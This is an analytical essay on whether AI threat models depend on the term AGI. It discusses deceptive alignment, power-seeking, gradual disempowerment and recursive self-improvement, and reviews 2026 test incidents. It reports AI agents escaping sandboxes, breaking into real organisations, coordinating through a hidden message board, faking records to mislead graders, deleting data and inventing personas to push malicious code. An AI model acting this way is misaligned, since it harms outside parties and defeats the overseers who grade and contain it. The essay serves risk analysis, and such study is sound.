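*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines AGI as AI that applies skills such as reasoning, memory and planning to a wide range of real-world cognitive tasks and performs them at least as well as people. This definition requires only the kind of generality people have, so LeCun's argument that humans aren't universally intelligent doesn't count against it.

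Ngo and colleagues assume that developers first train a large network to predict data such as text, then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The rewards depend on human raters' judgement. This produces a policy, a trained network that chooses actions. Much of their argument is about policies, and "AGI" matters mainly near the end.

#### Knowing when the raters are watching

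The first problem is that raters can reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, people rewarded a policy for grasping a ball with a claw. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to grasp the ball. Trial and error can produce this behavior in a policy that has no knowledge of people.

Situational awareness, a policy's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, would make such tricks harder to prevent. Suppose raters give 6 points for honest work, 10 points for a fake that fools them and −10 for a fake they catch. Faking scores higher on average than honest work only if the chance of being caught is below 20 percent. If raters catch 30 percent of fakes on average, a policy that can't tell the raters apart scores best by being honest. But suppose half the raters catch 5 percent of fakes and the other half catch 55 percent. A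 policy that can tell which kind of rater it has scores best by faking its work only for the first kind. Penalising the fakes that raters catch may then teach it to judge better when a fake will go uncaught.

This step requires knowledge of how AI training works and of how people judge results, but not human-level performance at most cognitive tasks. Ngo and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85 percent of a set of questions on topics such as its own architecture and training. The model had some of this knowledge, but the test didn't show that it would use it without prompting, which is their main concern. The later runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden solutions from METR's tasks are better evidence that models exploit weaknesses in how people score them.

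The step loses almost nothing when rewritten without the word AGI, but it still requires a model with some breadth of knowledge. A chess program that has seen only chess games can't learn that it has human supervisors, whereas a model trained on internet text is exposed to a great deal about AI training, whether or not its developers intended that. The separate specialist systems that Goldfeder and colleagues recommend would be safer in this respect, as long as their training data left such material out.

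#### Goals that reach beyond training

The second problem is that a policy can learn a goal that matches the reward in training but not afterwards. In another experiment, researchers rewarded a policy for opening boxes, each of which required a key. There were more boxes than keys in training, so collecting keys was always useful. When the researchers later provided more keys than boxes, the policy kept skilfully collecting keys it couldn't use.

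Ngo and colleagues are more concerned about goals that apply over long periods and in new situations than about harmless behavior such as collecting useless keys. They point out that InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained mainly to follow instructions in English, also followed instructions in French. They infer that a policy could extend a goal to bigger tasks and longer periods in the same way. For example, a policy might learn the goal of acquiring resources because resources help with so many tasks.

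A policy with such a goal and situational awareness might behave well in training to keep its goal, which Ngo and colleagues call deceptive alignment. Suppose a policy's goal gives it 1 point for each task on which it misbehaves, and it will do 100 tasks in training and 10,000 afterwards. If it misbehaves during training, the first penalty changes its goal and it gets no more points. A policy that looks only one task ahead takes the 1 point, and training removes the problem. A policy that looks further ahead behaves well for the 100 training tasks, then misbehaves on the rest and collects 10,000 points.

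The abilities needed here are long-range planning and applying what was learned in training to new situations. LeCun's argument about compounding errors has little force against this step, because during training the policy only has to do what the raters want, which training already teaches it to do, rather than carry out a long and delicate plan.

The tendency is less certain than the abilities. Ngo and colleagues leave open how far existing networks plan toward goals, and assume for the rest of their argument that policies will come to have far-reaching goals. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to behave well when the date indicated training and badly when it indicated use. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived safety training. Because the researchers trained the behaviour in deliberately, the experiment shows that it can persist once it exists,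 but not that ordinary training would produce it. This uncertainty doesn't depend on whether a system counts as AGI.

#### Seeking power

The third step is that a policy with a far-reaching goal will seek power because power would help it achieve that goal. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Ngo and colleagues cite a mathematical result by Turner and colleagues, who defined the power of a situation as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible rewards. They proved that in many environments the best policies for randomly chosen rewards tend to move toward situations with more power.

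But the policies that companies train don't have randomly chosen goals, so the theorem doesn't show how often they will seek power. Something can also be useful without being worth pursuing. A great deal of money would help most people achieve their aims, but few start a company to get it, because that would take years and might fail. Seizing a server might likewise not be worth the effort and risk for a policy. This objection applies equally to AGI and to a modest software agent. The step requires only the ability to recognize that a resource would help and to obtain it.

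#### Gaining control

Ngo and colleagues rely more on the term "AGI" when they argue that policies like these could take power from humanity. They say we should expect highly intelligent agents to be very effective at achieving their goals, so they consider deploying power-seeking AGIs an unacceptable risk even if nobody can identify a specific way for them to gain power. Here the term "AGI" implies that the system would find some way.

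To rewrite this step, we have to name the ways, and Ngo and colleagues sketch two. In one, AI assistants manipulate their users and take over more and more important decisions until they effectively control large organisations. The assistants would need to be persuasive, and good enough at office work that people keep delegating to them. In the other, AI systems design new weapons, gain access to factories that can make them, and use them to attack or extort people. These systems would need to be capable of scientific research, engineering, and either hacking or persuasion. Ngo and colleagues also argue that AGIs might rapidly build better AGIs, which would require skill at machine-learning research but not the rest of human cognition.

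The rewritten version is easier to check, because a critic can say which ability is missing. Richards's argument also becomes relevant again, since the weapons path requires combining several quite different abilities. But the rewritten version no longer covers paths nobody has thought of.

### Losing control to many systems at once

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system deceives anyone or tries to gain power. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well mainly because they couldn't function without people. Someone who buys coffee, for example, usually has the money because somebody needs her work.

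If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff may lose business to one that replaces them. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, as already happens in some oil-dependent countries. Replacing soldiers and police officers with machines might leave no one to refuse orders, which also worried Gubrud in 1997. Harmful ideologies have so far needed living people to spread them, which limited how destructive they could be, but AI systems could remove that limit.

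Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying and advertising that favour more AI. If governments respond to unemployment by giving everyone an income, people come to depend on the state just when it no longer depends on them. People as a whole might lose influence even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

This threat model can therefore replace AGI with many ordinary systems and the competition that leads people to use them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintended result of many systems whose competence can vary. If separate AIs predict protein structures, drive lorries and write laws, the workers they replace still lose their jobs, as they would if one AI did everything.

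#### How much of human work AI has to cover

The threat model still requires AI systems, taken together, to cover most human cognitive tasks, though no single system has to cover them all. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI differs from earlier technology because machines could come to perform "the full range of human cognitive tasks". Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others.

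A clinic example shows why the last few tasks matter. Suppose each patient needs an hour of diagnosis and an hour of nursing, and each hour costs $50. If AI takes over the diagnosis for $2, the total cost falls from $100 to $52, and the nurse still receives $50. The clinic depends on its nurses as much as before, and cheaper care may attract more patients and create more nursing jobs. If AI can also do the nursing for $2, people are paid nothing. Former diagnosticians may look for nursing jobs and push wages down, which would somewhat improve the clinic's position. Even so, partial automation can raise wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues show, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

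A lasting gap in what AI can do might therefore be a stronger objection to gradual disempowerment than to Carlsmith's argument. An APS system can be dangerous without being able to nurse a patient, but as long as clinics need nurses, nurses have some bargaining power. Critics who say AI will always be bad at some valuable work give a reason to doubt that people will become economically unnecessary. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the state will stop needing people, because a government could stop depending on human soldiers and police long before machines could do every job.

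#### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises an objection that does not depend on the definition of AGI. He says that Kulveit and colleagues describe only the feedback that makes matters worse and show society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that in practice people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and change laws. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door, which people can decide not to walk through.

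Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance through strikes, boycotts, protests and regulation, and argue that AI would weaken all of these. The disagreement is about whether resistance stays strong while people are losing influence. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the answer.

Suppose people begin with 100 percent of the influence over how society runs, and competition removes 4 percentage points a year. If resistance restores a tenth of the lost influence each year, the decline stops at 60 percent, where people regain the 4 points they lose. But people may need influence to resist. If the amount they restore also shrinks in proportion to the influence they have left, it never exceeds 2.5 points a year, so the decline continues to zero. If competition removes only 2 points a year, even this weaker resistance stops the decline at about 72 percent. How quickly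 companies and governments adopt AI could therefore determine whether people keep the power to correct the course, which is a reason to act early even if Jedlička is right.

Jedlička also suggests a danger that would be hard to describe without mentioning people's beliefs about advanced AI. He calls it a social singularity, a sudden break in society caused by people expecting a technological threshold. He compares such effects to a bank run, in which customers wrongly believe their bank is about to fail and make it fail by withdrawing their money. If enough people expect AGI to take their jobs or give a rival country control of the world, they might riot or start a war, even if AGI is impossible. Showing that AGI is only a slogan would remove this danger only if the people who believed in AGI changed their minds.

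### What a list of abilities leaves out

Replacing "AGI" with a list of abilities makes an argument easier to test, but a list written for this year's models may omit the ability that matters most next year. Ngo and colleagues warn that new abilities can appear in larger models with little notice. They mention research suggesting that progress looks gradual on the right measure, but they knew of nobody who had used this to predict a new ability before it appeared.

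A list of separate abilities may also miss dangerous combinations. Twenty abilities form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Testers who examine each ability separately could find nothing alarming in an agent that reads staff directories, imitates writing styles and schedules payments. Together, those abilities might be enough to steal from a company by sending invoices in a manager's name. People who speak of "general" intelligence often mean this capacity to combine skills for a new purpose, which a list of separate skills leaves out.

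An amateur who plays chess against a grandmaster can expect to lose without being able to predict the winning moves. Ngo and colleagues argue similarly that a power-seeking AGI would be dangerous even if nobody could identify its path to power. This argument is the best reason to keep a general term like AGI. But the chess prediction is reliable because the grandmaster has already won many games. If a system has a jagged profile, its skill at mathematics doesn't guarantee skill at politics, so a prediction that it would win a contest is only as good as the evidence that its abilities extend to that contest. Correlations between models' benchmark scores provide some of that evidence, though mostly for knowledge, reasoning and programming.

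A threat model can keep some of the benefit of a general term without using "AGI". One way is to add the ability to learn new tasks and combine old skills to its list of capabilities, and to test for that ability directly. Another is to leave room in the risk estimate for whatever the list omits. Carlsmith, for example, says he would add a percentage point or two to his 5 percent estimate for power-seeking that doesn't fit his six premises. The size of such an addition is a guess, but omitting it would treat the remaining risk as zero.

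| Threat model | What "AGI" does in it | Replacement | What the replacement loses | Criticism that still applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith: power-seeking systems | Nothing in the premises, though one forecast he cites uses the word | Advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness | Dangers from systems that lack one of the three | Such systems may be out of reach, or specialists may do the work without planning |
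| Ngo and colleagues: deception during training | Serves as shorthand for a capable and well-informed policy | Situational awareness, long-range planning and carrying over training to new situations | Almost nothing | Ordinary training may not produce far-reaching goals |
| Ngo and colleagues: taking power | Assures the reader that the system would find a way | Named paths, such as manipulation or weapons design, with the abilities each needs | Unforeseen paths and combinations of abilities | The necessary abilities may not come together |
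| Kulveit and colleagues: gradual disempowerment | Would stand for the range of human work that AI can do | Many systems that together do most work better and more cheaply | A single event that could serve as a warning | People may remain necessary for some work, or resist in time |
| Jedlička: social singularity | Names something that people expect | None, because the expectation causes the harm | The cause itself, if we remove people's beliefs about AGI | Expectations may fade, or lead to reform instead of conflict |

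## Incidents and danger thresholds of 2026 that did not depend on AGI

AI companies already do part of what the rewritten threat models call for. They set thresholds by naming abilities that would make a model dangerous, and they promise safeguards once a model has them. Two events in 2026 did not depend on any definition of AGI. OpenAI announced that a model had crossed one of its highest thresholds, and AI agents broke into real organisations' computers during tests.

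### How companies word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) opens with the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone, but its capability thresholds don't mention AGI. They cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level in any of these areas needs safeguards before release. One that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The framework addresses harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

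For self-improvement, a model is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The second condition is close to Good's idea of machines that design better machines, but people can largely check it by measuring how long the progress takes.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also set thresholds for individual abilities. All three companies have a threshold for help with biological weapons.

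| Company | What the model has to be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (High level) | Give novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Anthropic | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them |
| Google DeepMind | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |

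OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds by the skill of the person helped, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the person's resources and the resulting harm. A model that helped only trained but poorly funded biologists might therefore cross Google DeepMind's threshold but neither of the others. Any dispute over such a case would be about how much the model helps a particular kind of person, which an experiment can measure.

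OpenAI's framework also partly addresses the concern that separate tests miss dangerous combinations of abilities. In it, OpenAI warned in 2025 that a model able both to hack and to act alone for long periods could get around the company's safeguards. The framework is less suited to gradual disempowerment, because OpenAI tracks an ability only if tests of it closely follow the potential for harm. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the harm depends on how far companies and governments replace people, which no test of a single model can measure.

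### A Critical rating without a claim of AGI

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. It confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September, the first time it had placed a model at that level.

OpenAI considers a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when a person gives it only a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. These are few targets for a threshold that requires "many", but if OpenAI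 applied the threshold too readily, it erred on the side of caution.

ARC Prize published Astra's scores on 3 September, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. OpenAI declared the "AGI era" based on the higher of the two main scores, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. But in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize declines to call the model AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It points out that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world.

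OpenAI's framework, as worded, requires extra safeguards for Astra whether or not it is AGI. If the framework had instead required them for "AGI", Astra would have needed them by OpenAI's account but not by ARC Prize's.

A more specific threshold doesn't make the judgement independent, though. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. Its 2025 framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI also decided when it had met that condition.

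### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July, during a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was the year's best-known incident, and Astra took no part in it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI ran the agents with fewer safeguards than its released products have, to measure their full ability. It intended them to work alone and without internet access, but they could all fetch software from a shared internal server, and some used that server to leave each other messages and then to reach the internet.

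Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them, or 58 percent, joined the attack. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if there were 20,000, 3.5 percent took part. The agents read and acted on each other's messages, so we can't treat the 700 as separate decisions to attack.

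The agents were trying to pass their test. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings without solving the tasks, but they expected an automatic grader to also check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the attack did not help them.

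This incident illustrates the ability, tendency and access steps of a threat model together. The agents found previously unknown flaws and combined them over several days, which gave them access that OpenAI had tried to deny them. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. One hesitated, then took the word "GO" from another agent as permission. Others refused to take part. Agents also gathered passwords and access that the group might use later, which resembles the power-seeking in Carlsmith's argument. METR found faked records, all on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, so the agents were also trying to mislead their graders.

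The case doesn't illustrate deceptive alignment, which requires a far-reaching goal. OpenAI attributes it to cheating to earn reward, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. A model could behave in all these ways without having any goal beyond its test. According to Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

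The case weakens the hope that developers can prevent dangerous combinations of specialised AI systems by keeping them apart. OpenAI tried to keep these agents apart, but they divided the work among themselves.

OpenAI set the scope of METR's account, which Fortune (2026) gives as the events of 7 to 13 July, and this left out how OpenAI had handled earlier warnings. An internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. METR also relied heavily on AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable" to read the transcripts.

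### Anthropic's break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, models broke into a total of three real organisations. Anthropic had given each model a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the models connected to the internet.

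The three models responded differently when they encountered real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 identified a company as real but treated it as part of the exercise, then downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped once it identified its target as real.

The Opus 4.7 case resembles the software agent example, since the agent couldn't reach its intended target, found another way and damaged an outsider's records. The main difference is that Anthropic had asked the agent to attack something.

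Anthropic at first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that judgement. For a longer assessment, it reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with the evidence edited. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding history were more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it was willing to risk harm to finish its task.

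These experiments are better evidence of a tendency than the model's written reasoning, because Anthropic changed the evidence the model saw and checked whether its actions changed. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. The case therefore supports the claim that models will do harm to complete a task, but not the later steps, in which a model seeks lasting power.

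Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but we don't know how many of the runs gave the model an opportunity to attack a real organisation, so this rate doesn't tell us how likely a model is to attack when it can. When Anthropic built a simulated test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. These figures may not carry over to the real world either, because the newer models had said before acting that the environment was simulated.

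The first search had also missed a case from January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic discovered it about seven months later. US Rep. Casar's office had already objected in a letter that the earliest of the first three incidents went unnoticed for about three months.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks, with the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. In 10 of the runs, AISI counted a total of 19 unsanctioned actions by agents on the live internet against real people or organisations.

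Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). These percentages are a poor guide to how often either model would do this again, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the actions, but says that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

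Blake Richards treated programming and manipulating people as separate skills. In this case, a model combined the two in one plan without anyone asking it to. The manipulation failed, so the case is evidence that a hacking agent may try to manipulate people, but not that it is good at doing so.

The test was partly to blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond its task, and AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But in other runs, agents went beyond the task even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI doesn't know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls this "genie behavior". The term fits all three cases because the agents pursued their assigned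 tasks by means that nobody wanted.

### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and held back a large training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes this caution to the incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. Anthropic became the second of the leading laboratories to announce a pause, according to Nolan (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that it stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August.

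In September, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The companies gave specific reasons for these decisions, such as a model's skill at hacking or its failure to respect limits. The pauses were short. They are evidence that the companies took the danger seriously enough to accept delays, but not of how large it is.

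### How far the incidents generalise

All three cases come from tests in which agents were told to attack something and important safeguards were switched off. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in such tests could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the released product's instructions and software. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI has no clear indication of similar behavior outside testing.

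The damage was also tiny compared with the harms in the main threat models. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires more than $1 trillion of damage, whereas these agents obtained passwords and limited private data, deleted some records and ran malicious code on a small number of systems. A permanent loss of human control would take several further steps that these incidents did not test.

The cases also don't establish that harm grows with ability. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, while Astra, which is much better at hacking, never did. Anthropic's newer models also misbehaved less often than Mythos 5. But a more capable model can do more damage each time it misbehaves. If it misbehaves a third as often but causes ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage more than triples. The reported problem with GPT-6.1 Astra is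 also a reason not to assume that each new model will behave better than the last.

A lack of known incidents proves little when nobody has searched the logs thoroughly. In a March 2026 review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without major incidents. By then, an early version of the model had broken into outside systems during a test, and nobody had noticed. The break-in doesn't refute METR's conclusion, which was about catastrophes.

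### Whether containment would have been enough

LeCun attributes the year's incidents to leaky sandboxes, and there is a good case for this. Cutting off the internet would have prevented the break-ins in Anthropic's tests and the actions on the live internet in AISI's. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also stresses missed warnings and gaps in monitoring. Engineers and managers know how to work on these problems, and Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI have all since tightened their controls.

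This explanation fits Anthropic's and AISI's cases better than OpenAI's. Anthropic had left internet access open by mistake, and AISI had opened it on purpose. OpenAI had blocked access and tested the barrier, but the agents got through by using flaws nobody knew about. How well a barrier works depends on the ability of the model behind it, so a sandbox that held last year's models may not hold next year's. Monitoring can also fail. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

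Developers can also try to reduce the tendency directly. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the model before that training showed no misbehaviour that severe. Flawed training can therefore cause this behaviour, and fixing the flaws should reduce it, though Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause.

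A company that uses an agent to maintain its software will need such improvements more than a testing laboratory does. The laboratory can disconnect its agents from the internet, but the company's agent needs internet access and some passwords to do its job.

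## Threat models that need a turning point, and the case against one

Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI tightened their controls after the incidents of 2026. Learning from accidents in this way works only while AI improves slowly enough for people to apply the lessons. Some threat models include a turning point after which AI improves too fast for that, or one system becomes too powerful for anyone to stop. Proponents of these models have usually put the turning point at AGI or soon after.

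### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers turned I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into an argument with explicit premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls a system "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" if it is more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The argument has three premises:

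1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He also adds "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research.

Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. First, the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Landgrebe and Smith would reject the first reason, since they think nobody can model the brain well enough to emulate it. Chalmers answers similar critics by pointing out that AI doesn't have to be an ordinary computer program. If the brain relies on some other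 physical process, engineers could use that process too.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that engineers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't improve the process to get more intelligent children. Copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent either. Engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm, though, so the premise is plausible if AI comes from machine learning.

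The third premise depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than 100-fold in 49 generations.

It isn't clear what "100 times as intelligent" means. Massimo Pigliucci, another philosopher, complained on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ in a talk. Chalmers's paper does define them, but only by comparison with people and mice. Chalmers admits that the argument may succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another.

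Chalmers therefore restates the argument without the word "intelligence". The new version needs one capacity that amplifies itself. Programming ability would qualify if better programmers can write programs that are better still at programming. Improving this capacity must also improve others that people care about, such as the ability to do science or design weapons. A critic who thinks no intelligence is general can no longer object to the concept, and has to argue that programming ability would improve without the others. Blake Richards argued roughly this, and Chalmers accepts that the question is open. The correlations between benchmark scores support Chalmers on maths and reasoning, but they are little evidence either way on persuasion.

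Chalmers also notes that an intelligence explosion could in principle start below human level, with a system that is poor at most things but good at improving AI. On his account, then, an explosion doesn't strictly need AGI.

### Decisive strategic advantage

An intelligence explosion would not by itself put one system in charge of the world. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argues for that further step. Bostrom thinks the explosion would probably produce superintelligence within minutes to a few years. One project would then probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) summarises and criticises his argument.

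The faster AI improves, the larger the gap in ability that a given head start produces. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path, with one three months behind. The leader is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival if ability doubles every year, and about 8,000 (2^13) times as capable if it doubles every week. Bostrom accepts that slower progress would give rivals more time to compete and everyone else more time to react.

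Two further claims complete the argument. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis, which Carlsmith also uses, is that power helps with almost any goal. A dominant system with the wrong goal might therefore take resources that people need to survive.

### The turning point without the word AGI

We can restate the threshold as "AI that does AI research without people". This is more specific than AGI, because the system wouldn't have to nurse patients, drive lorries or run a law court. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses this kind of description and warns that if AI systems could fully build their own successors, people might be more likely to lose control of them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that automation will expand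 each leading laboratory's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands.

These arguments no longer use the word AGI, but they still rely on a turning point. When OpenAI published two pieces about recursive self-improvement (RSI) on the same day, Willison wrote of the term, "I think it's their new AGI". An article titled *RSI Is the New AGI* describes how the phrase "erupted on social media" after an Anthropic report. The suspicion that AGI is a sales pitch can easily be applied to RSI too.

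Like "AGI", "recursive self-improvement" means different things to different people. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) finds that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for improvement that needs no people. The first kind already exists, but the other two may never happen.

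*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids the term and separates the ideas. AI research is automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs when AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in the number of researchers or chips. Neither guarantees the other. AI could replace every researcher and still make slower and slower progress if good ideas became scarce, and progress could accelerate while people still did part of the work.

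The threat model needs both an AI that can do research and a feedback loop strong enough to change the pace. The rewritten threshold therefore leaves out a necessary condition, the feedback loop.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Suppose each generation of AI helps build the next. In one case, each gain in ability is half as large as the last, and in the other, it is 10 percent larger.

| Generation | Total when gains halve (1, 0.5, 0.25, ...) | Total when gains grow by 10% (1, 1.1, 1.21, ...) |
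|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.31 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 15.9 |
| 50 | 2.000 | 1,164 |

The first total never exceeds 2, while the second grows without limit. More generally, if each gain is r times the last and r is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − r). With r = 0.9 the limit is 10, and with r = 0.99 it is 100. Shrinking gains can therefore still take AI a long way, possibly past the point where it becomes dangerous.

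Timing also matters. Chalmers quotes an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which AI systems design faster computers for themselves to run on. The first doubling in speed takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physics rules out infinitely many doublings, but speed might still increase greatly before reaching a limit.

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, Ȧ the rate at which researchers improve it, and C the capability of the resulting models. Progress accelerates by itself if

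ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The first term covers how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. This effect is often weak because the easy ideas are found first. The product covers the feedback loop in which better algorithms make better AI models, which then find better algorithms. Suppose the first term is 0.3, a 1 percent gain in efficiency makes models 0.5 percent more capable, and a 1 percent gain in capability speeds up research by 1.2 percent. The sum is 0.3 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so percentage growth slows unless people add more researchers or chips. If better research agents raise the 1.2 to 1.6, the sum becomes 1.1 and growth accelerates.

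This is a stricter requirement than the one in the table. Gains that grow by 10 percent each round eventually produce steady exponential growth, which corresponds to a sum of exactly 1. With a sum of 0.9, progress still has no limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition through a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

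R = χa/σ.

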